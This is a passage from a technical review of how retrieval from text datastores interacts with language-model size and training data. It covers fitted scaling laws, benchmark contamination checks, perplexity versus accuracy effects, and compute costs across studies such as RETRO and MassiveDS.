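Gains in individual subjects do not divide clearly between recall and reasoning. The ten subjects where the smallest model gained most include medical genetics (21 points), philosophy (18) and high school physics (17). In physics, the gain fell to 6 points when the datastore was limited to a sample the size of the model's training data. However, MMLU has only 151 questions in that subject, so the drop amounts to about 17 answers.

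In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) separately tested Llama 3.1 8B with ten passages retrieved from a datastore they built, which held 380 billion words from the kinds of text used in training. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.8% in STEM and from 72.0% to 77.9% in the humanities. STEM gained slightly more points, but retrieval removed a smaller share of its errors (17% against 21%). STEM's advantage over the humanities may therefore depend on the retrieval system and the model. The general benefit is better supported, since accuracy improved on all five benchmarks and Lyu and colleagues report that the gains persisted up to 70 billion parameters.

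Retrieval and extra training also change different answers. With retrieval, the 6.4-billion-parameter model scored about the same on MMLU as the 12.6-billion model without it. Yet retrieval changed only 28.1% of the smaller model's answers, while 39.7% of answers differed between the two models when neither used retrieval. Fang and colleagues inferred that when retrieval fails to help, the model has usually ignored the retrieved text rather than been misled by it.

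Their numbers put a limit on the distraction loss. If retrieval changed 28.1% of answers and raised accuracy by 11.9 points, it can have turned at most 8.1% of all answers from right to wrong. That is at most 17% of the answers the model had right, well below the losses that Pandey measured in smaller models. MMLU's four fixed options may keep the loss small, because a model cannot be marked wrong for copying a wrong name from a passage or phrasing an answer differently.

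### Rare facts and mathematics

Fang and colleagues also tested the five models on the obscure facts in SimpleQA and the 500 competition problems in Math-500. Retrieval from the full datastore improved both scores substantially, but the effect of model size differed between the two benchmarks.

SimpleQA accuracy depended mostly on whether the datastore contained all of Wikipedia. When each model's datastore matched its training data, the scores fell into two groups. The two smallest models, trained on only part of Wikipedia, formed one group, and the three largest, trained on all of it at least once, formed the other. The smallest model still scored about 34% when retrieving only from its own training text. On Math-500, the same model scored 32.0% with a random sample as its datastore and 26.8% with its exact training text. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap to chance or to test questions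 in the datastore.

Further tests with Llama 3.1 8B showed how much datastore quality matters for rare facts. The model answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly without retrieval and 74.0% with retrieval and reranking. A commonly used 2023 version of Wikipedia gave 55.4%, and a 2025 version gave 59.1%. Fang and colleagues noticed that both versions often lacked bullet points, tables and the boxes of key facts beside articles, so they extracted the text again from the original web pages. Their version alone gave 69.0%.

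Adding the pages outside Wikipedia that the question writers had cited raised accuracy further, to 85.2%. Few of those pages are in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training collections, so this result is closer to a test with supplied passages than to ordinary search. A multiplier would mean little for SimpleQA, because closed-book accuracy of 1.5% is at the very bottom of the curve, and estimating the compute needed to reach 74% without retrieval would take an enormous extrapolation.

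A dataset that is better for training is not always better for retrieval. In an earlier study, models with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% on MMLU when trained on DCLM and 42.9% when trained on FineWeb-Edu. As datastores for Llama 3.1 8B, the two datasets performed about equally (76.4% and 76.6% with reranking). So a multiplier measured with one training dataset may not hold for another, even if retrieval works equally well with both.

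### Test questions in the datastore

Collections of web text often include exam questions, sometimes with their answers. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500 in theirs. If a retriever finds the exact question with its solution, the improvement in accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model uses knowledge.

They therefore removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem, and retested the models. The MMLU gain was almost unchanged, while the Math-500 gain shrank but remained substantial. They did not run this check on SimpleQA, where the retriever is supposed to find documents that answer the question.

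Matching runs of tokens catches copies but not paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tried standard filters on training data and found that they removed few of the reworded duplicates. Its examples include programming benchmarks, so we can't infer from it how many paraphrased MMLU questions were in Fang's datastore. Some of the 23% reduction in errors could still come from those paraphrases.

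The filter applied only to the retrieved documents. The models had already trained on the unfiltered text, which may also have raised their closed-book scores, so contamination could have increased or decreased the multiplier overall.

### More compute when answering

Retrieval also combines well with repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is taken as final. Fang and colleagues tested both with Llama 3.1 8B, which reasoned in writing before each answer. For the last row of the table, they also chose more varied passages and gave the model a different random selection of them on each attempt. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

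| Method | MMLU | MMLU multiplier | Math-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 71.6% | 1.0 | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Repeated sampling only | 75.3% | 2.1 | 55.9% | 31.4% |
| Retrieval | 76.6% | 2.8 | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| Retrieval and reranking | 77.7% | 3.6 | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| The same with repeated sampling | 81.0% | 8.1 | 64.3% | 36.1% |
| The same with varied passages | 82.1% | 11.1 | 64.4% | 36.8% |

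Repeated sampling added nearly as many points with retrieval as without it. The multipliers for reranked retrieval and sampling were 3.6 and 2.1. Their product is about 7.5, close to the 8.1 that the two methods achieved together, so they seem to fix largely different errors. The benefits can be uneven across subjects. On GPQA, reranked retrieval added 8 points in physics but less than 1 in biology.

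Llama's score on Math-500 was limited partly by how well it chose among its own attempts. When GPT-4.1 mini selected the most consistent solution from those attempts instead, the final score rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, though the higher score reflects the two models together.

The figure of 11.1 covers only training compute. Running a model many times on long prompts takes much more compute per question than asking it once. Whether the saving in training compute is worth this extra compute depends on how many questions the system will answer.

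### Size and training data changed together

Fang and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model, with 12 times the parameters of the smallest, also had 11 times the training text. Either increase could have narrowed the gap.

Llama 3.1 8B is close in size to Fang's smallest model, which has 6.4 billion parameters, but was trained on far more text per parameter. Its closed-book MMLU score of 71.6% is almost the same as that of the 36.8-billion-parameter model. Its retrieval gap with reranking is also close to that model's, at 6.1 points compared with 6.7, while the 6.4-billion-parameter model has a gap of 11.9. Its error ratio is 0.79, near the 0.77 of the other five models.

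The gap seems to depend on how much knowledge a model already stores, whether from more parameters or more training. The comparison is imperfect because Llama was instruction-tuned and generated reasoning before answering.

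## A fitted law for model size, training data and datastore size

To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, researchers have to train models of each size on several amounts of text, as Singh and colleagues did. Their models use OLMo-2, an openly published design, in six sizes: 30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, also the main web collection in Fang's experiment. They also varied the size of the datastore, up to 20 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts performance from model size, amount of training text and datastore size.

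In the main experiment, the datastores came from a part of DCLM that the models had not trained on. Singh and colleagues shuffled the chunks once and filled each datastore from the start of the same list, so every datastore contains all the smaller ones. A difference in results between two datastores therefore comes from the added text rather than from a separately drawn sample. Every model received the top five chunks from the same retriever.

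The chunks were up to 900 tokens long. Five full-length chunks come to 4,500 tokens, more than the 4,096 tokens of context the models were trained with, so some of the retrieved text probably never reached the models.

Six of the nine benchmarks are multiple-choice. SciQ, OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC test science, while CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag test everyday knowledge. StrategyQA has yes/no questions. Only Natural Questions and SimpleQA ask for short factual answers without listing options.

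### Three ways to score an answer

The main measure is gold-answer perplexity, the model's perplexity on the answer marked as correct. Singh and colleagues took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole answer, divided it by the number of characters, and exponentiated the result. Lower is better, and a model that is certain of the right answer has a perplexity of 1. "Michio Sugeno", the answer to the earlier question about the Rosenblatt award, has 13 characters. A model that gives it a probability of 0.1% has a perplexity of 1.70, and one that gives it 10% has a perplexity of 1.19.

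This measure can improve even while a model gets every question wrong, which makes it convenient for fitting curves to small models' results. But it ignores the probabilities the model gives to the other answers. Singh and colleagues therefore used two more measures for the multiple-choice tests. For the Brier loss, they rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, then summed the squared differences between those probabilities and a perfect answer, which gives 1 to the correct option and 0 to the rest. They also computed the error rate, the share of questions on which the model's highest-scoring option was wrong.

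### The formula

For models without retrieval, Singh and colleagues used the same form as Hoffmann's law, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

P(N, D) = A × (N / 10^9)^−α + B × (D / 10^9)^−β + L0

The law has separate fitted constants for each benchmark. On Natural Questions, α is 0.36 and β is 0.35, so doubling either the parameters or the training text cuts the corresponding term by about 22%.

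The constant L0 is supposed to be the perplexity that remains with unlimited parameters and data, but some of the fitted values can't be taken literally. On SciQ it is 0.95, although perplexity can't fall below 1. On StrategyQA it is 7.67 per character, so even an unlimited model would give a three-letter answer such as "yes" a probability of only 0.2%. A model that split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" would give the correct answer 50%. Gold-answer perplexity therefore depends on how much probability a model gives to the form of the answer, as well as on whether it can identify the correct one.

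The full law subtracts a term for retrieval, where R is the number of tokens in the datastore:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N / 10^9)^−δ × ((D / N) / 10)^−ζ × log(1 + η × R / 10^9)

Without a datastore, the logarithm is zero and only the closed-book law remains. The parts of the new term work as follows:

- C sets the size of the gain for a reference model with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter. For that model, the two factors after C both equal 1.
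- The exponent δ (delta) controls how the gain changes with model size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more, and if it is negative, larger models gain more.
- The exponent ζ (zeta) does the same for the number of training tokens per parameter. If it is positive, lightly trained models gain more.
- The logarithm makes the gain grow with the datastore, by less and less for each added token. The constant η (eta) sets how early the growth slows down.

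With the invented values C = 0.01, δ = 0.3, ζ = 0.2 and η = 10^6, and a datastore of 1 billion tokens, the term's natural logarithm is 13.8, so retrieval lowers the reference model's perplexity by 0.138. For a model with 100 million parameters and the same 10 tokens per parameter, the size factor is 0.1^−0.3, or about 2, so retrieval lowers perplexity by about twice as much, 0.276.

Now suppose both models train on the same 10 billion tokens. The smaller one then has 100 tokens per parameter, which multiplies its gain by 10^−0.2, or 0.63. Its perplexity falls by 0.174, only 26% more than the larger model's. In general, when the amount of training text is fixed, the gain varies with size as N^(ζ − δ), so smaller models gain more only if δ is greater than ζ.

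"The effect of model size" can therefore mean two things. The Gopher models were all trained on the same amount of text, while Fang's models were trained on text in proportion to their parameter count. Even if the same law held for both families, the benefit of retrieval could change with size at different rates, or in different directions.

### Does the gain depend on the model?

The simplest alternative is an additive term, which drops the two factors for size and training and leaves C × log(1 + η × R / 10^9). Any two models with the same datastore, including the two in the invented example, then get the same reduction in perplexity, whatever their size and however much text they trained on. The first version of Singh's paper used such a term.

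To compare the two forms, Singh and colleagues divided the model configurations into five groups, fitted each formula to four of them and predicted the fifth. They kept all the datastore sizes for a given model and amount of training in the same group. Splitting them up would have made the test too easy, because a model's score with one datastore is a good guide to its score with a slightly larger one. The average relative error was 7.04% with the additive term and 6.29% with the interactions.

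That is an improvement of about a tenth, which is modest for two extra exponents. The error is a percentage of total perplexity, and the retrieval gain is only part of that total, so a formula could predict perplexity fairly well and still be wrong about how the gain changes with size.

The signs of the exponents are better evidence of an interaction. In the fits for seven of the nine benchmarks, retrieval improved perplexity more for smaller models and for models with less training per parameter. Singh and colleagues trained the three smallest models three times each from different random starting points, and the quality of the fits changed little on most benchmarks, though it varied more on StrategyQA.

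The formula's average error rose to 10.96% when it predicted model sizes left out of the fit, mainly because it did badly at predicting the 30-million-parameter model from the larger ones. Forecasting requires predicting larger models from smaller ones, where the errors were presumably smaller. But the longest upward step that can be tested with this data is from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, which is short compared with the distance to a frontier model.

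### Why perplexity and accuracy point in opposite directions

When Singh and colleagues fitted the law to error rates instead of perplexity, the pattern reversed, and larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval on all six multiple-choice benchmarks. The difference is too large to put down to noise in the fits. When they resampled the data to estimate a range for the exponents, the ranges for perplexity and error rate did not overlap on any of the six benchmarks.

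An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two models answer the same four-option question with and without a retrieved passage. The first four rows give the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt, and the remaining probability goes to other text.

| | Small model, closed-book | Small model, open-book | Large model, closed-book | Large model, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
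| Correct option | 1% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong option 1 | 4% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong option 2 | 2% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong option 3 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Correct option's share of the four | 12.5% | 12.5% | 40% | 50% |
| Perplexity, if the answer has 10 characters | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Result | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The passage makes the correct answer four times as probable for the small model, and the model's perplexity falls by about 0.2. But the passage also makes every wrong option four times as probable, so the model is no closer to choosing correctly. This could happen if the small model uses only the subject of the passage. If the question and passage are both about planets, for example, all four planets listed as options become more probable. The large model's perplexity falls less, by about 0.05, but only the correct option becomes more probable, which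 is enough to change the answer.

The Brier loss supports this explanation. It is a smooth measure, like perplexity, but it compares the correct option with the wrong ones, like the error rate. On five of the six benchmarks, the Brier loss and the error rate agreed on the direction of both effects, while perplexity and the error rate agreed on only one. The reversal appears once the measure includes the wrong options, so all-or-nothing scoring is not the cause.

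Work on models without retrieval had already identified the same mechanism. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly scores on individual multiple-choice questions correlated with training compute in five model families. On the hard version of ARC, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability by the total for all the options, and scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

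Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) had earlier concluded that a model can put more probability on the listed options without choosing the correct one more often.

The small models' advantage on perplexity comes partly from measuring gains as differences rather than ratios. If retrieval doubles the probability of a 13-character answer, it multiplies perplexity by 0.948 for any model. A model that starts at 1.70 improves by 0.088, and one that starts at 1.19 improves by 0.062. The worse model appears to gain more, although retrieval doubled the answer's probability for both. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a critical review of scaling studies, Emadi (2026) warns more generally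 that the choice of score can change how two resources seem to interact.

People who use a model to answer questions care about accuracy, and Singh and colleagues base their claims about practical performance on the error-rate and Brier results. Those results mean the retrieval gap widened with model size up to 3 billion parameters. The error ratio must also have fallen, since the larger models made fewer errors without retrieval and retrieval removed more of them.

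In Fang's MMLU results, by contrast, the gap narrowed steadily from 6.4 billion parameters upward. The two results are consistent with the gap formula, which allows the gap to rise and then fall as models grow. But the experiments used different benchmarks and retrieval systems, and neither covers both sides of the supposed peak.

Singh and colleagues obtained no usable fit for accuracy on Natural Questions or SimpleQA, presumably because models this small answer so few of these questions correctly. The law therefore covers only perplexity for factual recall, where evidence on accuracy would be most useful. The widening gap in accuracy comes from multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, and it may not carry over to questions where the model has to produce a name or a date itself.

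### Most of the gain comes from a small datastore

Singh and colleagues tested datastores with up to 20 tokens per model parameter. In the median case, a datastore with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed for a model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, increasing the datastore from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens would therefore typically add little.

The gain levels off too early for the formula to fit exactly. The fitted η reached 10^6, the highest value that Singh and colleagues allowed. With that value, the logarithm is 10.3 for a datastore of 30 million tokens and 16.8 for one of 20 billion, so the predicted gain grows by 63% while the datastore grows by a factor of nearly 700. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts that a datastore of 1 billion tokens provides 82% of the gain from 20 billion, less than the observed median of 91%. The retrieval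 term therefore reflects whether the model has a datastore at all more than how the benefit grows with the datastore's size. The estimate of η also can't be interpreted on its own, because a higher limit would have produced a higher estimate.

The large gain from such small datastores is surprising. One token per parameter is 30 million tokens for the smallest model, or about 33,000 full-length chunks. A random sample of the web that small is unlikely to contain the answers to many questions about specific people and dates. Much of the early gain may therefore come from text on the right subject, which makes the words of the answer more probable. This lowers perplexity even if the text doesn't show which answer is correct.

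Singh and colleagues read samples of the retrieved text and found that it often matched the topic of a factual question but lacked the name or date needed to answer it. Sometimes a passage supplied the missing detail. For example, when asked when people were last on the Moon, one model changed its answer from "200 years ago" to 1972 after the retriever found part of an Apollo timeline. In other cases, the passage changed the answer from one wrong value to another. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the retriever mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and retrieval made little difference.

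In another test, Singh and colleagues added the correct answer to the search query. No real user could do this, but it shows what a better search of the same datastore could achieve. Results on SimpleQA improved, so the retriever had been missing useful passages in the datastore. Larger models improved more, which fits the idea that they make better use of good passages. Retrieval still made little difference on the arithmetic problems or on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a text.

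We can therefore conclude only so much from the 91% figure, because it comes from a single simple retriever. If the search ranks passages that are merely on topic above passages that contain the answer, enlarging the datastore adds more of both, and the five chunks that reach the model may get no better. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used far larger datastores in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* and found gains "without obvious saturation", so we should not treat the early levelling-off as a general limit.

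### Training tokens saved per datastore token

Singh and colleagues also expressed the benefit of retrieval as a saving in training text, in much the same way as Fang and colleagues expressed it as a saving in compute. They took the perplexity that a model reached with retrieval and used the closed-book law to find how many training tokens the same model would have needed to reach it alone. Call that number D_eff. Then

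tokens saved per datastore token = (D_eff − D) / R

A value of 2 means that adding a token to the datastore is worth as much as training on two more tokens. These are the values for models with different amounts of training:

| | 1 training token per parameter | 10 per parameter | 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.72 | 13.63 |
| ARC, easy | 0.38 | 27.83 | 64.40 |
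| ARC, hard | 0.06 | 9.14 | 11.20 |
| SciQ | 0.20 | 11.69 | 78.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.32 | 6.05 | −10.49 |
| StrategyQA | 7.89 | 0.95 | 105.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | 677.93 | 1,216.95 | 1,951.00 |

The first version of the paper put the break-even point at about 4 training tokens per parameter. Below that ratio, training on a token usually helped more than storing it for retrieval, and above it, storing the token usually helped more.

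The values rise with training mostly because further training becomes less useful. A model that has already seen 100 tokens per parameter needs much more text to improve even slightly, so a small gain from retrieval is equivalent to many tokens. CommonsenseQA is the extreme case, with a fitted β of only 0.087. At that value, halving the part of perplexity due to limited training data would take about 2,900 times as much text, so almost any improvement from retrieval looks enormous when converted into training tokens. Fang's high multiplier for STEM subjects had a similar cause.

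The saving in the table can grow in tokens while shrinking as a proportion of the training text. For a model with 1 billion parameters and a datastore of 1 billion tokens, retrieval on Natural Questions would be worth 2.7 billion extra tokens after 10 billion tokens of training (27%) and 13.6 billion after 100 billion (14%). On the easy version of ARC, the proportion would fall from 278% to 64% over the same range.

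The values for heavily trained models are also very sensitive to errors in the fit. With β at 0.35, as on Natural Questions, a 10% error in the remaining data term changes D_eff by about a third. For a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, that is about 35 tokens per parameter. If the datastore holds one token per parameter, this error is well above the 13.6 in the table. As with Fang's multipliers, any gap between the model and the fitted curve counts as an effect of retrieval. The negative value for OpenBookQA could mean that retrieval did harm there, or only that the curve was slightly off.

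The first version of the paper also divided the drop in perplexity by datastore size, and concluded from the result that small models benefit most. That measure favours small models whenever datastores grow in proportion to the models. If a 30-million-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model each had one datastore token per parameter, and retrieval lowered perplexity by the same amount for both, the small model would score 100 times higher.

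### Text the models had already seen

A datastore can help a model by giving it new information or by showing it training text again, and Emadi points out that separating these effects requires different controls. Singh and colleagues compared a datastore of held-out text with one taken from each model's own training text, using their larger models. The training-text datastore produced 72–92% of the reduction in perplexity that the held-out datastore did. Fang and colleagues found much the same on MMLU with larger models.

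The storage experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest a reason. The parameters may retain very little of a detail that appears only once or twice in the training text, and retrieval adds that detail to the model's input.

The remaining 8–28% probably underestimates how much new information helps. Both datastores came from the same web collection, and popular facts appear on many pages, so the held-out text must have repeated much of what the models had already seen. A datastore of news from after training would differ far more from the training text. Some of the gain from both datastores may also come from the text being on topic, whether or not the model had seen it before.

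Singh and colleagues suggest that developers divide their text between training and retrieval, but their own results weaken the case for a strict division. A developer can train on a document and also put it in the datastore, which keeps most of the benefit of retrieval without giving up any training text. Even a strict division would take little text away from training. If one datastore token per parameter is enough, the datastore would need about a twentieth of the text at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and a smaller share for models trained on more tokens per parameter.

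## Larger datastores in place of larger models

Singh's datastores held at most 20 billion tokens. Other researchers have built datastores of more than a trillion tokens and tested them with models of several sizes, so we can ask how much text a small model must search to match a larger one.

### Retrieval during training

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind design that uses retrieved text throughout training instead of getting it in a prompt afterwards.

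RETRO splits a text of 2,048 tokens into chunks of 64. To predict a chunk, it uses passages similar to the previous chunk. It embeds chunks with BERT, an older language model, and finds the nearest ones, called neighbours. Each neighbour comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document, which often help predict what comes next. The search excludes neighbours from the document RETRO is training on, because they could contain the text it has to predict.

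A small network then encodes the neighbours as vectors. Every third layer of the main model, starting with the sixth, has a step called chunked cross-attention, which computes a weighted average of these vectors for each position in the text, with the largest weights on the vectors that match that position best. The neighbours take up no room in the model's ordinary input.

Borgeaud and colleagues trained four models without retrieval, ranging from 132 million to 7 billion parameters, and a RETRO version of each, which had 8–30% more parameters. RETRO had the lower loss at every size, and the improvement did not shrink as the models grew. Borgeaud and colleagues describe the gain as constant and comparable to using about ten times as many parameters.

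Those two descriptions differ slightly. Under Kaplan's law, a model with ten times the parameters has a 16% lower loss, whatever the starting size. Larger models already have a lower loss, so the absolute reduction would be about a quarter smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. That difference is easy to miss in a plot with four model sizes.

The gain also grew with the datastore, which ranged from 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia to about 1.7 trillion tokens of mixed text. On Wikitext-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, a model without retrieval had a perplexity of 23.0. Retrieval from 18 billion tokens of the mixed text reduced this to 20.3, from 179 billion to 15.0, and from 1.8 trillion to 3.9. The 3.9 is so low partly because the datastore still contained some of the test articles. Retrieval from the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia alone gave 19.0, so a small datastore similar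 to the test text did better than a random mixture over four times as large.

Copying does not explain all of RETRO's gains, because it also did better, at all sizes, on Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited after DeepMind collected the datastore. It gained least on summaries of news articles, where the article contains all the information needed for the summary.

The smallest RETRO model improved with up to 10 retrieved neighbours, and the largest with up to 40. These improvements were in loss, not accuracy, and the only question-answering test used the largest model. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, it scored 45.5% with Wikipedia passages, compared with 30.4% for the closed-book model. We therefore can't tell from RETRO how the accuracy gain from retrieval changes with model size. Researchers have since trained RETRO models with up to 48 billion parameters, which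 *GPT vs RETRO* (2024) used to study fine-tuning.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, later fitted RETRO's loss on web text with a more flexible formula. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes (once any irreducible loss is subtracted), and their formula joins several such lines with smooth bends. With one bend it is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

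where a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, c0 is the first slope, c1 is the change in slope, d is the position of the bend and f is how gradual it is. Caballero and colleagues used model size as x in one fit and datastore size in another. Both times they left out the largest values and predicted them accurately.

This fit is weak evidence of a scaling law for model size. RETRO has only four sizes, so the fit used at most three points. That is too few to determine the six constants in the formula with one bend, because many different curves pass through three points. Caballero and colleagues themselves note that, for many tasks plotted against model size, a good forecast needs considerably more than seven points.

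### What models trained with retrieval remember

A model that can always look facts up during training may store fewer of them. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) tested this in *More Room for Language* by training models of 9, 28 and 98 million parameters, each with and without retrieval, to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. The retrieval models received a paraphrase of the complete text instead of search results, so they always had the information they needed. The researchers then removed the retrieval part, briefly adjusted the model to work without it, and tested its knowledge.

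The scores below would be 100 if the model always ranked the correct word first and 50 if it always ranked it second:

| Parameters | T-REx, trained without retrieval | T-REx, trained with retrieval | SQuAD facts, trained without retrieval | SQuAD facts, trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 39.2 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| 28 million | 47.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| 98 million | 53.6 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 15.8 |

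Models trained with retrieval stored less factual knowledge at every size than models trained without it. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the separation between knowledge and language ability grows with scale. This holds for the SQuAD facts and for the average of their three knowledge tests, but on T-REx the smallest model lost the most knowledge.

The models trained with retrieval were better at grammar and worse at following long passages. They lost less knowledge when Samuel and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the paraphrases with random text, so the effect would presumably be weaker with a real search program, which often retrieves irrelevant text. Their models were very small, and they warn that the pattern could change at a billion parameters.

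If we measure the retrieval gap by switching off retrieval in a model that trained with it, we could overestimate the gap, because the model's closed-book score may be lower than that of an ordinary model of the same size. Borgeaud and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate models without retrieval.

### A trillion tokens for ordinary models

Shao and colleagues gave MassiveDS, a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, to models that had no special training for retrieval. About 83% of the datastore is general web text, and the rest includes Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. They tested Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), four Pythia models (1 to 12 billion) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion). Each prompt contained the three best passages, of up to 256 words each, and five worked examples.

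Shao and colleagues indexed the full datastore once, because building a new index for every datastore size would have taken too much computation. They then retrieved the top 1,000 passages for each question. To imitate a datastore one tenth as large, they kept each of those passages with a probability of 10% and gave the model the best three that remained. This gives the same result as sampling the whole datastore first, provided that at least three passages remain. Even at 1%, the smallest size they tested, at least three remain 99.7% of the time.

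These are the results for Llama 2 7B, in per cent:

| | Closed-book | 2018 Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, Llama 2 7B beat closed-book Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It also beat closed-book Llama 3 8B, a stronger model of about the same size. With 100 billion datastore tokens, Pythia 1B matched Pythia 12B on both tests, and with a larger datastore it scored higher.

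On MMLU, accuracy rose with datastore size for all the Llama models, but no smaller model overtook a larger one. On MedQA, only Llama 2 7B clearly benefited from a larger datastore. The Pythia models stayed near chance on both exams even at 12 billion parameters, with or without retrieval, while the OLMo models, which were trained on more and better data, improved steadily. Shao and colleagues infer that models learn to extract a stated fact early in training, but need more ability to reason with retrieved text. They add that MassiveDS has few textbooks, so its passages may also have been less useful for exams.

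A datastore can replace at least a twelvefold increase in parameters when a small model has to recall a fact, but on MMLU it could not make up for the difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### Charging the datastore as compute

A datastore has a cost too, because an embedding model has to process every token in it. Shao and colleagues added this to the training cost and asked what accuracy a given total could buy. They used the standard approximations

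training compute = 6 × model parameters × training tokens

datastore compute = 2 × retriever parameters × datastore tokens

The factor is 6 for training because each token requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the backward pass takes twice as much computation. Embedding needs only the forward pass. It also uses a much smaller network, the retriever Contriever, which has 177 million parameters.

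With retrieval, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reaches the same accuracy as the 12-billion model on the two factual tests with about a twelfth of the compute. Training the smaller model on 300 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^21 operations, and embedding 100 billion datastore tokens adds only 2%. Training the 12-billion model on the same text takes 2.16 × 10^22 operations. The larger model had 25 training tokens per parameter, so unlike the largest Gopher model, it was not short of training text.

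To draw a compute-optimal curve, Shao and colleagues took versions of each model saved at different points in training and combined each with datastores of different sizes. The curve joins the combinations whose accuracy no other combination matched with less total compute. They drew a separate curve in the same way for models without retrieval. At the same compute, accuracy was higher on the curve with retrieval, except that Pythia showed no meaningful trend on the two exams.

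The saved versions are an imperfect substitute for complete training runs because their learning rates were still too high, the same problem that misled Kaplan's group. The high rates lower scores on both curves, and we can't tell which curve they lower more.

The result also depends on the embedding model. Singh and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Contriever. Embedding all of MassiveDS with a model that size would take 2.3 × 10^22 operations, slightly more than training the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. In their experiments, embedding the largest datastore took 12 times as much compute as training the 30-million-parameter model, but a quarter as much as training the 3-billion-parameter model. Many models can share one datastore, however, so counting all of the embedding compute against each model overstates the compute it requires.

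None of this includes the compute used to answer questions. Shao and colleagues note that retrieval adds compute through longer prompts and the search itself, and that using a smaller model can offset some of it, but they leave the calculation to others. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter model that processes 12 times as much text as a 12-billion-parameter model therefore saves no compute on input, and a few retrieved passages can easily make a short question 12 times longer.

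Singh and colleagues estimate that answering a million questions with retrieval would add compute equal to about 2% of their largest training runs. At that rate, the extra compute would match the training compute after roughly 50 million questions, which a popular service would soon exceed.

Searching the datastore takes little arithmetic. Ning and colleagues put it at about 7 million operations per question, compared with 1.7 trillion for running even the smallest of their models. Their figure covers only the comparison of vectors and leaves out embedding the question, which takes about 2 trillion operations with Singh's large embedding model. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. According to Lyu and colleagues, MassiveDS needs over 12 terabytes of memory to answer without delays of several minutes, unless the search runs on many machines. They reduced this to 456 gigabytes with a smaller, filtered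 datastore and a compressed index, and recovered most of the lost accuracy by comparing the best candidates again with uncompressed vectors.

### Exchange rates between text and parameters

Ning and colleagues measured how much more text a small model needs to retrieve from to match a larger one. They divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts, or shards, and tested five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with 1 to 12 shards. The models always received eight chunks, so adding shards changed only the range of text searched.

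For each pair of neighbouring sizes, they looked for the smallest number of shards with which the smaller model matched the larger model with one shard. A match on either exact match or F1 was enough. WebQuestions contains questions suggested by Google's search box. The last column, which follows from their results, gives the larger model's lead when both search one shard:

| Model sizes | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Lead on Natural Questions, in points |
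|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 6 | 10 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 1.7B and 4B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4B and 8B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 8B and 14B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

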